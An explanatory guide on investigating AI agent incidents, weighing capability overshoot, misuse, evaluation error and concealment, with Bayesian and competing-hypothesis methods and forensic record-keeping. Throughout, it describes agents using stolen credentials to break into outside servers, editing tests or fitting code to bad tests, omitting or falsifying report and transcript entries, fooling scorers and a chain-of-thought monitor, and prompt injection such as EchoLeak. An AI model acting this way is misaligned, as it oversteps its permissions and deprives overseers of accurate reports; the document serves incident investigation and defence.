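# Telling capability overshoot, misuse, evaluation error and concealment apart after an AI incident

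## The four explanations and what each one claims

Working out why an AI system did something harmful or unauthorised is harder with agents than with chatbots. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running commands or browsing the web, so a single run can contain hundreds of actions and more than one cause of trouble. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event involving agent use that directly or indirectly causes harm. Its method comes from aviation and other industries that treat accidents as chains of causes.

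Four explanations need checking in almost any such case:

- Capability overshoot: the system could do something its developers had not intended, or had judged it unable to do.
- Misuse: a person supplied or steered the harmful goal.
- Evaluation error: a flaw in a test's tasks, set-up, scoring or interpretation caused the behaviour or misdescribed it.
- Concealment: the model did something, or deliberately left something out, that serves to give a person or an automated check a false picture of what it did.

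### One incident, four accounts

In one invented case, a company is testing a coding agent on routine maintenance work. One task is to repair a program that processes invoices and then write a short report. Partway through, the agent finds that it needs a sample data file that is not on the machine. It searches the disk, finds an access key in an old configuration file, uses the key to log in to another firm's storage server, downloads the file and completes the repair. Nobody gave the agent that key. Its final report describes the repair in some detail but does not mention the key or the server.

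The model runs commands through a harness, the software around it that gives it tools, memory, limits and a budget (Ezell and colleagues call this scaffolding). The agent works inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, but here the sandbox let a connection out. A scorer, the program or model that decides whether an agent passed an evaluation task, tried the repaired program and recorded a pass. The transcript records this run's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and their results. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts or answers.

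The scorer's verdict is of little use to the investigators because it covers only whether the repair works. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of web agents working under a written safety policy, in which nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved policy violations. A scorer that tracks only success would have counted these as passes. The network log is also of little help, since it shows one login and one download whatever the cause. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts sandbox escapes by root cause rather than surface behaviour because an escape can start with an attacker or with an agent's own mistake.

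On the overshoot account, the developers believed that the agent could not do this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the "inability" argument that can support such a belief. Developers test a model for a dangerous capability, the model scores below their threshold, and they conclude that no special safeguards are necessary. If the company had left its sandbox loosely secured because of such a test, the login would show that the result was wrong or out of date, and the company would need to review any other safeguard that relied on it.

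The misuse explanation claims that a person intended the login. The employee who wrote the task may have phrased it so that the agent would fetch something from the other firm's server, or an outsider may have planted an instruction in the configuration file, next to the key. Researchers have shown that planted instructions can work. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Shah and colleagues define misuse more narrowly, as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, which would exclude the outsider's email. The wider definition is more practical for an investigation, because there is a human culprit to find whether the instruction came from the employee or an outsider.

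An evaluation error could be a fault in the test or a misreading of its result. The test designers may have forgotten to include the sample file, leaving the agent no permitted way to finish. Or they may have set up the "other firm's server" as a dummy and the key as bait, and whoever read the result mistook this for a real break-in.

The concealment explanation is that the agent left the key and the server out of its report to make the run look clean. It doesn't explain why the agent logged in at all. If the instructions asked for three sentences about the repair, and the agent also left out its harmless searches, the omission is probably innocent.

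Capability overshoot concerns what the system could do, misuse concerns where the goal came from, evaluation error concerns what the test caused or measured, and concealment concerns whether the account of events is true. Because these are separate questions, proving one explanation neither proves nor rules out the other three.

| Explanation | Claim | Least evidence that would support it | What would refute it | Remedy |
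|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability overshoot | The agent could do something its developers had not intended or had judged it unable to do | A dated forecast, test result or design document that excludes the ability, and a run in which the agent shows it | Earlier documents in which the developers expected and accepted the ability, or proof that outside help supplied the hard part | New capability tests, with tighter containment until the results are in |
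| Misuse | A person supplied or steered the harmful goal | An instruction, planted text or act of tampering that points to the harmful goal and reached the agent before the act | A complete record of the agent's inputs with nothing of the kind in it | Restrict the person and close the channel they used |
| Evaluation error | A flaw in the test caused the behaviour or misdescribed it | A specific flaw, such as an impossible task, and a plausible path from it to the behaviour or to the misreading | The behaviour persists after repair of the flaw, and independent records confirm the events | Repair the test, run it again and correct any published result |
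| Concealment | The model acted, or left something out, so as to give a false picture of what it did | A material gap or falsehood in the agent's account, and a sign that the agent had the missing fact and chose to keep it back | The agent disclosed the fact elsewhere, no longer had it, or followed instructions that kept it out of the report | Check the agent's reports against independent logs, and retrain the model |

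The "least evidence" entries give the minimum evidence needed before an explanation is worth investigating seriously. When several explanations meet that minimum, choosing between them requires comparing how probable the evidence is under each.

### Ability, permission and inclination

Ability is what an agent can do with the tools and effort available. Permission is what its user and developer have authorised. Inclination is what it tends to do when it has both the ability and the chance. The invented agent lacked permission, but that doesn't mean it exceeded its expected ability, because reading a key from a text file and logging in with it is ordinary work for a coding agent. If the agent had broken the encryption on a locked key or found an unknown flaw in the server, overshoot would be a serious candidate.

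METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has an overreach scale that mostly measures breaches of permission. METR (2026) defines overreach as how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, and its examples include breaking out of sandboxes and using resources outside the agent's remit. But the grading also depends on skill. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's catalogue of 44 cases, assigns each incident to a tier by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, then places it within that tier by how hard a human would have found the same feat. A high overreach score can therefore reflect a grave breach of permission, difficult hacking, or some of each, so it is weak evidence of overshoot without a record of what the developers expected.

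*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), a preprint, reports a fairly clean experiment on inclination. Ozer and Nti gave seven models the same 20 small Python tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so a correct solution could not pass them all. They told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, but also that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. They counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the test file or wrote its solution to fit the bad test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs between them. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs, and the other four models in 65% to 86% of theirs. (The researchers added Gemini and Kimi K3 after registering their plan, so those two results are exploratory.) Every agent had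 the same tools and permissions, and a cheat could be as small as one extra line of code, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain such a wide spread.

A model's answers about how it would act are a poor guide to how it tends to act. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas from Ozer and Nti, then cheated in 103 of 120 coding runs.

A model's inclination also shifts with its set-up. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later said, in a statement that Defense One (2026) quoted, that the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This is OpenAI's own figure, and the word "can" makes it closer to a best case than an average. Still, an investigator who uses the finished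 product to reproduce an incident from a bare test harness may fail and wrongly conclude that the model is harmless.

A model's ability also depends on the set-up. Testers measure it through elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's best performance. Shah and colleagues warn that outsiders may discover a technique that substantially boosts a model already on release, which would give users capabilities that have not passed safety testing. When a developer says a model "cannot" do something, this means only that the model did not do it with the tools and effort the developer tried.

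### Overlaps and gaps

Suppose the test designers did forget the sample file, and the agent's chain of thought shows it recognising the key as someone else's, using it anyway and deciding to leave it out of the report. Then evaluation error and concealment both occurred, and neither excuses the other. Shah and colleagues also allow for overlap in their scheme, which divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms from the interaction of many people and systems, with no single one at fault). They call these areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company.

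The Hugging Face intrusion was also a mixture. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found impossible test tasks, agents that recognised their activity as out of scope, and efforts to deceive an automated scorer. OpenAI wrote that preventing a repeat would take investment in alignment and control as well as security.

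Researchers disagree somewhat about how to record such mixtures. Ezell and colleagues keep every link in the chain. They sort causes into system factors (training and design), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors (failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out). They accept that these categories blur, because each link may suggest its own repair. In their example of an agent that leaks private data after reading a malicious web page, one repair is to filter the agent's inputs better and another is to block the page. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), which concerns the automated diagnosis of failed agent runs, uses a stricter rule, which is to find the first failure and treat the final error as a symptom. Under that rule, a broken environment or a wrong scorer remains a fault outside the model even if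 the agent also made a mistake. This avoids blaming models for other people's bugs, and one label per failure may be enough for cleaning up a set of test tasks. But applied alone to the invented incident, the rule would attribute everything to the missing file and leave out the stolen access and the silence about it.

Some incidents fit none of the four. The agent may have mistaken the key for a shared company key that anyone could use. That would be a mistake, meaning a harmful act by a model that did not realise it was going against what its user or developer wanted. If the model does realise this and proceeds anyway, it commits a knowing violation, which many authors call misalignment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum essay on investigating why models misbehave, treats this as the central distinction, and drawing it takes experiments on what the model knew. Words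 like "knew" imply less here than they do with people. Ezell and colleagues use their cognitive categories as labels for observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind.

A model can knowingly violate a rule without hiding it. Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment explicitly includes cases where the model causes harm without trying to conceal it. Ozer and Nti found many such cases. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of its 120 runs and clearly explained the conflict to the user in 70 of those, which they call disclosed cheating. Gemini 3.6 Flash never gave a clear explanation. Across all 467 cheating runs, two AI judges agreed that the agent's reasoning had recognised the conflict in 97%, but they found that the agent both knew about the conflict and failed to disclose it in only 34%. Some reports that fell between clear disclosure and nondisclosure were true but misleading.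 For example, "All tests pass" is accurate after a cheat of this kind but doesn't tell the user how the agent made them pass. The report in the invented incident has the same fault.

METR's catalogue supports the same conclusion with less clear-cut cases. Of its 44 incidents, 25 combine overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. These counts don't show how often agents deceive, because METR picked the most interesting examples from its own tests and otherwise relied largely on what companies chose to publish.

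### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If the company blames only the missing file, it will add the file, rerun the task, see a clean pass and close the case. Customers will then run the agent on machines that also have missing files and stray keys. The opposite error is to start expensive retraining when the instructions were at fault. Ozer and Nti added one sentence to their tasks, telling the agents that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. Cheating fell to zero in 280 runs. That result is consistent with the task having been the problem, but also with a model that behaves well only where someone has foreseen the exact conflict, and real work has many conflicts that nobody foresees.

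How strong the remedy needs to be also depends on the diagnosis. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple text filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

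Wrongly blaming a person harms that person and helps no one else. If the company suspends the employee who wrote the invoice task but the sandbox still allows outbound connections, the next employee's agent can do the same thing. Training can also reduce one problem while making another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Their argument is about future, generally intelligent systems, but the worry also applies on a small scale, because an agent that serves its user's aims more faithfully will also do so for a user with bad aims.

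The same Alignment Forum essay also warns that sensational claims make a real case harder to believe later. It lists ten cases of alarming model behaviour for which researchers later found benign explanations.

People make early judgements under time pressure and with little of the record. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. It is uncertain whether stopping it would have prevented the July intrusion, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched after July 7. Near the end of July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work to be cheating. Four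 weeks later, after analysing about 1,300 transcripts with the chains of thought intact, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had realised the activity was out of scope and unethical, and had joined in anyway. Clearer instructions might have been enough if the agents did not think they were cheating, but would not have been enough if they already understood that they were crossing a line.

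## Weighing rival explanations against the evidence

Evidence supports an explanation only if it is more probable under that explanation than under its rivals. In the invoice case, the agent's report left out its login to another firm's server. An agent that wanted to hide the login would leave it out, but an agent that writes careless reports often would too. If careless agents omitted such logins as often as secretive ones, the omission would not be evidence of concealment, though an investigator who already suspected concealment would take it as confirmation.

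### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. For two rival explanations, A and B, it is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The prior odds compare explanations A and B before the evidence E comes in, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing E if A is true, divided by the probability of seeing E if B is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

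Suppose, for illustration, that the investigators start with odds of 1 to 9 that the omission was concealment rather than careless reporting. They rerun the task many times, and in half of the runs they tell the agent that an engineer will check its report. The agent omits the login only in those runs.

| Evidence | Probability if concealment | Probability if careless | Likelihood ratio | Odds of concealment afterwards |
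|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 9 (10%) |
| The report omits the login | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 to 6 (14.3%) |
| The omission occurs only when the agent expects a check | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.67 to 1 (62.5%) |

The omission itself hardly helps to distinguish concealment from carelessness, but the pattern across the reruns helps a lot, because a careless agent has no reason to forget the login only when someone is going to check. The pattern's probability under concealment is just 0.5, since a secretive agent might well hide the login every time, but that is still ten times its probability under carelessness.

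The probability of concealment depends heavily on the prior. With a combined likelihood ratio of 15, it is 13% if the prior odds are 1 to 99 and 94% if they are even. The prior should come from the same model's record in similar work, if it has one. In Ozer and Nti's coding experiment, Kimi K3 clearly disclosed most of its cheating and Gemini 3.6 Flash never did, so an average over all the models would be a bad prior for either. Investigators who can't agree on a prior can still report the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own priors.

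Multiplying ratios is only safe if each new item adds information to the ones before it. Suppose the investigators receive a memo about the reruns and then another team's summary based on the same reruns. If they count the pattern twice, the odds rise to 16.7 to 1, or 94%. The correct ratio for the summary is 1, because anyone who has read the memo already knows what the summary will report, and the probability stays at 62.5%. A second batch of reruns with the same prompts would add some evidence, but less than the first, because any quirk in the prompts that produced the pattern by accident would probably produce it again. If the pattern's chance of recurring were 0.9 under concealment and 0.6 under carelessness, the second batch would have a ratio of 1.5 and raise the probability to 71%.

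Leaving out a rival explanation can distort the result more than a poor probability estimate. For example, the notice about the engineer's check may also have asked for a short report. If this third explanation has twice the prior probability of concealment and predicts both the omission and the pattern equally well, the probability of concealment falls from 62.5% to 28%, even though the odds of concealment against carelessness are still 1.67 to 1.

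The explanations being compared must also be mutually exclusive. More than one of the four main explanations can be true of the same incident, so it makes no sense to choose between concealment and misuse. Each explanation needs to be weighed against its own alternatives. For example, concealment can be weighed against innocent reasons for an omission.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Few investigators have reliable probabilities to multiply. Intelligence analysts have the same difficulty, and Richards Heuer developed a method for them that works without numbers. It appears in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), and his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

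1. List every reasonable explanation, preferably in a group whose members see the problem differently. Keep an explanation that merely lacks support until something counts against it. Heuer's example is deception, since a competent deceiver leaves little evidence in plain view.
2. List the evidence for and against each explanation. Include assumptions, and anything that should have turned up but didn't.
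3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, marking the item as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each explanation.
4. Reword, add or merge explanations where necessary, and remove evidence that does not help to separate them.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
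6. Find the few items on which the ranking depends, and ask what would change if they were wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the less likely ones.
8. State in advance which later findings would change the conclusion.

Heuer considered the third step perhaps the most important. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not much about which illness it is. Most evidence for a favourite theory similarly does little to distinguish it from its rivals. Heuer also allowed analysts to fill each cell with the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true. Dividing one of these probabilities by another in the same row gives a likelihood ratio.

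An illustrative matrix for the omission might look like this, if the notice about the check did ask for a short report:

| Evidence | Concealment | Careless reporting | Instruction to be brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report omits the login | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The omission occurs only when the agent expects a check | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The report also omits harmless file searches | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

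Step 4 removes the first row. The instruction to be brief is then the leading explanation, because none of the remaining evidence is inconsistent with it. Step 6 shows that this result depends on the wording of the notice. If the notice didn't ask for brevity, the middle entry in the last column becomes "inconsistent" and all three explanations tie. They tie because counting inconsistencies gives a mild one the same weight as a severe one. An agent that hides a login might easily leave out dull searches too, whereas a careless agent would rarely produce the pattern in the second row.

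Later versions of the method grade each cell from −2 to 2, but they still add up only the negative scores. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) show how this can go wrong in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. An explanation with four items strongly in its favour and one strongly against scores −2, so it loses to an explanation with almost nothing in its favour and one weak item against, which scores −1. They suspect this scoring comes from misapplying Karl Popper's point that a single black swan refutes "all swans are white". Explanations of a particular event are seldom universal claims, so one conflicting fact seldom refutes them.

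### Whether the method improves judgement

The most detailed test on working analysts gives little support to the method. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly divided 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation into two groups of 25. One group had half a day of training in the method and then used it, while the other worked however they liked. Both groups judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as his age and languages. They also knew what percentage of each tribe shared each fact. By Bayes' rule, the best answer is the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%, if the facts are independent of one another within each tribe.

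Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose Conda, compared with eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Training did change how the analysts worked. Fifteen trained analysts checked how far their conclusion depended on its assumptions, compared with one untrained analyst, but only three trained analysts used the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 untrained analysts. Heuer's steps don't explicitly account for such base rates, and the answer to this task depended on them. Arithmetic on the task's figures shows that someone who ignored the sizes but did everything else perfectly would have chosen Acanda, the smallest tribe.

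The study also didn't quite test the method as Heuer wrote it. Only five of the 25 trained analysts ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Dhami and colleagues answer that this is how the method works in practice. They also doubt that the method would do better on real cases, where the evidence is murkier.

Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same 50 people gave at the end, so the two papers count as one experiment. The trained group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the untrained group's by 21, a difference that could be chance. The trained analysts were much better at rating which facts were useful, but those who did this best gave no more accurate probabilities than the rest. Both groups' probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100%, averaging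 177% for the trained group and 154% for the untrained. Replacing each person's answers with the closest set that adds up to 100%, and then averaging across all 50 people, cut the error by 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came from combining just two or three people's answers.

Other experiments point the same way:

- Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented graffiti cases, with vague evidence from informants of varying reliability. Users of the method were no more consistent than people working without it. They also tended to score evidence that favoured neither side as if it favoured one.
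- Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, compared it with general information about bias among 191 law students judging a criminal suspect. Both groups mostly asked questions that could clear the suspect, and their ratings of his guilt did not differ.
- *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, an early test with only 24 people, found less bias among users who had no experience of analysis but no benefit for those who had.

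Bayes' rule is not an easy replacement for Heuer's method. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared it with a method that breaks Bayes' rule into steps. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people handle correlated evidence. Users of Heuer's method tended to score two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent, which is the double counting described above. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

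Training and software may help more. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a short lesson in Bayesian reasoning. The share who, in all eight problems, chose the explanation they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%. The study compared the same people before and after the lesson, so practice may explain part of the rise. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, had 25 teams use a program that draws a map of causes, takes probabilities as input and does the calculation. On three problems, the teams did far better than 58 individuals using ordinary office software. But the teams also had discussion and special training, the developers wrote the problems, and the problems supplied the probabilities, which an incident investigator has to estimate.

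These results favour keeping the parts of Heuer's method that make people list rival explanations and question their key evidence, but dropping the count of inconsistencies. Two or three investigators can estimate the likelihoods separately and then average them. They should agree beforehand which items of evidence share a source.

### Triggers, contributing factors and but-for causes

When several explanations turn out to be true, investigators still need to know how much each one contributed to the harm. The probability that an explanation is true doesn't measure this, so a 62.5% probability of concealment does not mean that concealment caused 62.5% of the harm.

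A but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. A contributing factor made the harm more likely or more serious, whether or not the harm depended on it. A triggering cause is the event that started the sequence leading to the harm. The same fact can fall into more than one of these categories.

Investigators can often test what caused an agent's behavior with a counterfactual rerun, which means running the same situation again with one feature changed. With people, they mostly have to imagine what would have happened otherwise. Suppose they build a safe copy of the invoice task with a dummy server, and the agent logs in to the server in 30 of 100 runs (an illustrative figure). When they restore the sample file, the agent never logs in. When they instead close outbound connections, it tries about as often but never gets through. The missing file was therefore both the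 trigger and a but-for cause. The open connection was also a but-for cause, but it had been open for months without triggering anything.

Suppose the instructions also told the agent to finish "whatever it takes", and removing those words cuts the logins from 30 to 12. The words were a contributing factor. If they never prevent a login that would otherwise have happened, they were also a but-for cause of about 18 in every 30 logins. Nobody can tell whether the original login was one of the 18, because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

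Changing one feature at a time can miss a cause. If the old configuration file held two working keys, removing only one would not stop the logins, so neither key would pass the but-for test, even though removing both would stop them. Ezell and colleagues describe a real case in which causes may have combined. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI suggested that several changes to the model's training had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the problem.

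The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. Even the company's decision to buy the agent would pass, so investigators have to pick out the causes that someone could reasonably have changed. The test doesn't help determine fault either, since the missing file may have been necessary for the login even if the agent knew that the key belonged to someone else.

### System, contextual and cognitive factors

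Ezell and colleagues base their chain of causes on accident-investigation methods, and the one they describe most fully is aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. It has four levels: the organisation's own processes, unsafe supervision, the conditions that made an unsafe act more likely, and the unsafe act itself, such as a pilot's error. Investigators are expected to look for what led to the unsafe act as well.

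Their own three groups of causes, for agents, cover the following:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They are the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. In the invoice case, training may have rewarded finished tasks however the agent finished them.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular job. The missing file, the open connection and the readable key are all examples.
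- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent carries out the job. An agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation), misunderstand what a subscription is (understanding), choose an insecure form for card details (decision-making) or forget to handle errors (action).

Cognitive errors are the most direct cause of the harm, and the other two groups of factors contribute to them. The scheme is most useful at Heuer's first step, where people tend to think of too few explanations. It also matches each group with the records that would reveal it. But it has no procedure for deciding which suspected factor is real or how much it mattered, so investigators still need likelihoods and reruns.

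It also leaves out part of the aviation system, whose top two levels concern management. Ezell and colleagues cover the design of the agent but have no separate group for the people who supervise it. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw suspicious activity and let the evaluation continue. An aviation investigator would examine that decision as a question of supervision, but someone using the three groups could easily miss it.

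It is less clear whether human categories of error suit models. Ezell and colleagues use these categories to look for patterns among failures. For example, some models refuse a harmful request in plain English but comply when it is written in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. Ezell and colleagues call this a failure of understanding because the model did not recognise the request as malicious. But the model must have decoded the request to carry it out. A person who could read the message well enough to obey it would normally also see that it was harmful, so calling this a failure of understanding implies a confusion that the model may not have had.

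The categories also suit an agent that fails at its task better than one that skilfully does something else. Ezell and colleagues include unwanted goals under decision-making, but that category also covers honest misreadings of what the user wanted. Their analysis of EchoLeak, the Microsoft Copilot flaw, has a related problem, because public information doesn't show whether Copilot failed to tell the attacker's hidden commands from the user's requests or recognised them and obeyed anyway. Even a full transcript would not settle every such case, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. In nearly all the cheating runs in Ozer and Nti's experiment, the agents had recognised the conflict in their reasoning. Those runs would count as errors of decision-making, but that label does not separate a badly judged compromise between two instructions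 from a deliberate breach.

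## Preserving the record and gaining access to it

Investigators need records to weigh the possible explanations, and some records disappear before anyone knows there has been an incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, gives the European Commission's view that the early signs of a serious incident are often scattered, short-lived and easy to overwrite. The Commission therefore wants companies to keep records continuously instead of starting when something goes wrong.

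Containing an incident can also destroy evidence. By early July 2026, agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages agents had been leaving there for one another. Wijk and colleagues later saw only one transcript from before the wipe. Replacing the compromised server was sensible, but responders should copy a server before they replace it.

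### What to collect

| Record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Full transcript, including the chain of thought | What did the agent read, consider and do, and in what order? |
| System and user prompts, with dated versions | Did anyone request the harmful act, or forbid it? |
| Account records | Which person or program started the run, and with whose credentials? |
| Exact model version and settings | Which model acted, and can investigators run it again? |
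| Harness and scorer code | What could the agent see and do, and what counted as a pass? |
| File-system snapshots from before and after | Was the key, missing file or planted instruction there at the start, and what did the agent change? |
| Network logs | Where did the agent connect, when, and how much data moved? |
| Safeguard settings | Which filters and monitors were on, and what did they flag or block? |
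| The affected party's own logs | What reached the outside system, and what damage did it do? |

Ezell and colleagues distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what a developer should keep and hand over on request. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they usually lack sensitive material such as the chain of thought.

Some of these routine records can settle the cause of an incident. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed a change to the system prompt. Someone who had the conversations but not the dated prompts could easily have blamed the model's training. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests stops it from looking up a customer's orders. Without the tool's error messages, the generic advice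 would look like carelessness.

The transcript also needs to show what was in the model's context at each step. During long runs, many harnesses replace older text with a summary, which is called compaction. When Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, it found that compaction can matter. One model, Claude Mythos 5, took nearly 1,900 actions, and its context was compacted twice. The researchers stopped copies of the run at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It almost never acknowledged this shortly before the second compaction, but did so about 40% of the time just afterwards. An investigator who reads such a transcript from the start may know things that were no longer in the model's context.

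Investigators can use the safeguard settings to judge whether the same thing could happen in a released product. In these tests, Anthropic's models ran without the cyber safeguards of its released models. The company later tested its protections on the incidents and found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three it had studied in depth. But a new monitor that reads the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

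### Ranking the records by independence

A record is more independent the less the agent, or anyone with a stake in the diagnosis, could have shaped it. From weakest to strongest:

1. The agent's final report. The agent decides what goes into it, so it is good evidence of what the agent told people and poor evidence of what happened.
2. The chain of thought. The model writes this too. It can show what the model considered, but it can't confirm that an event took place.
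3. Tool calls, results and files stored within the agent's reach. Software creates these records, but an agent with enough access may be able to change them.
4. Logs on the developer's other systems, such as its network gateway and account database. An agent can't alter these without breaking into them, but the developer controls them and has an interest in the outcome.
5. The affected party's logs. The developer can't edit these, and normally the agent can't either.

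Falsified tool calls are already a practical problem. In the Hugging Face incident, agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they analysed contained false entries of this kind. Those they found were all small tests and easy to spot. They found no agent that had successfully edited its logs afterwards, but could not rule it out.

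Investigators also have to check that the agent couldn't have altered a log. An agent with administrator access to a server may be able to rewrite that server's logs, no matter who owns the server, so the list of credentials the agent held is part of the evidence. A log is safer on a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

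The affected party may also notice the incident first. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

The most independent records are often the least informative about motive. A server log can prove that an agent logged in with a stolen key, but not whether the agent believed the key was shared. To find that out, investigators need the chain of thought and reruns, and they can easily claim too much from the chain of thought alone. In July 2026, Anthropic said its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims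 based only on what Claude said it believed.

### Checking one action and building a timeline

In the invented invoice case, the investigators might have these entries for the agent's login and download, with illustrative times:

| Source | Entry | Time on that source's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Agent runs the login command | 14:02:10 |
| Company's network gateway | Connection to the other firm's server opens | 14:02:11 |
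| Company's network gateway | A 48-megabyte transfer begins | 14:02:32 |
| Transcript | Agent submits its report and the run ends | 14:04:00 |
| Other firm's server | Login with the key, from the company's address | 14:05:41 |
| Other firm's server | Download of a 48-megabyte file begins | 14:06:02 |

The clock on the other firm's server is probably three and a half minutes fast. The gateway and the server each recorded a connection followed 21 seconds later by a transfer of the same size. Subtracting three and a half minutes from the server's times puts the login at 14:02:11 and the download at 14:02:32, in line with the gateway. Without that correction, the login appears to have happened after the agent had finished, which would suggest that a person was using the same key. The investigators should still compare the two clocks directly and check that the server has no second login with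 the same key.

The same method works for longer incidents. Investigators choose events that appear in at least two independent sources and use them to work out the difference between the clocks. A dashboard that draws its data from the transcript does not count as a second source. Investigators then convert all times to one time zone and place the remaining entries between the chosen events. Each entry should keep its original time and a note of how uncertain the corrected time is.

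A mismatch can also have several causes. If the other firm's server had a login with no matching command in the transcript, the agent might have falsified the entry, someone else might have used the key, or the transcript might be incomplete. Incomplete transcripts are common. Most of those that Wijk and colleagues received lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset, and some seemed to stop early. A gap is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless it falls at a suspicious point and investigators have ruled out the ordinary causes.

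### Why reruns often fail

A counterfactual rerun needs a faithful copy of the original situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the saved message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live external services. A website may have changed since the incident, and investigators cannot let an agent attack a real company again as a test.

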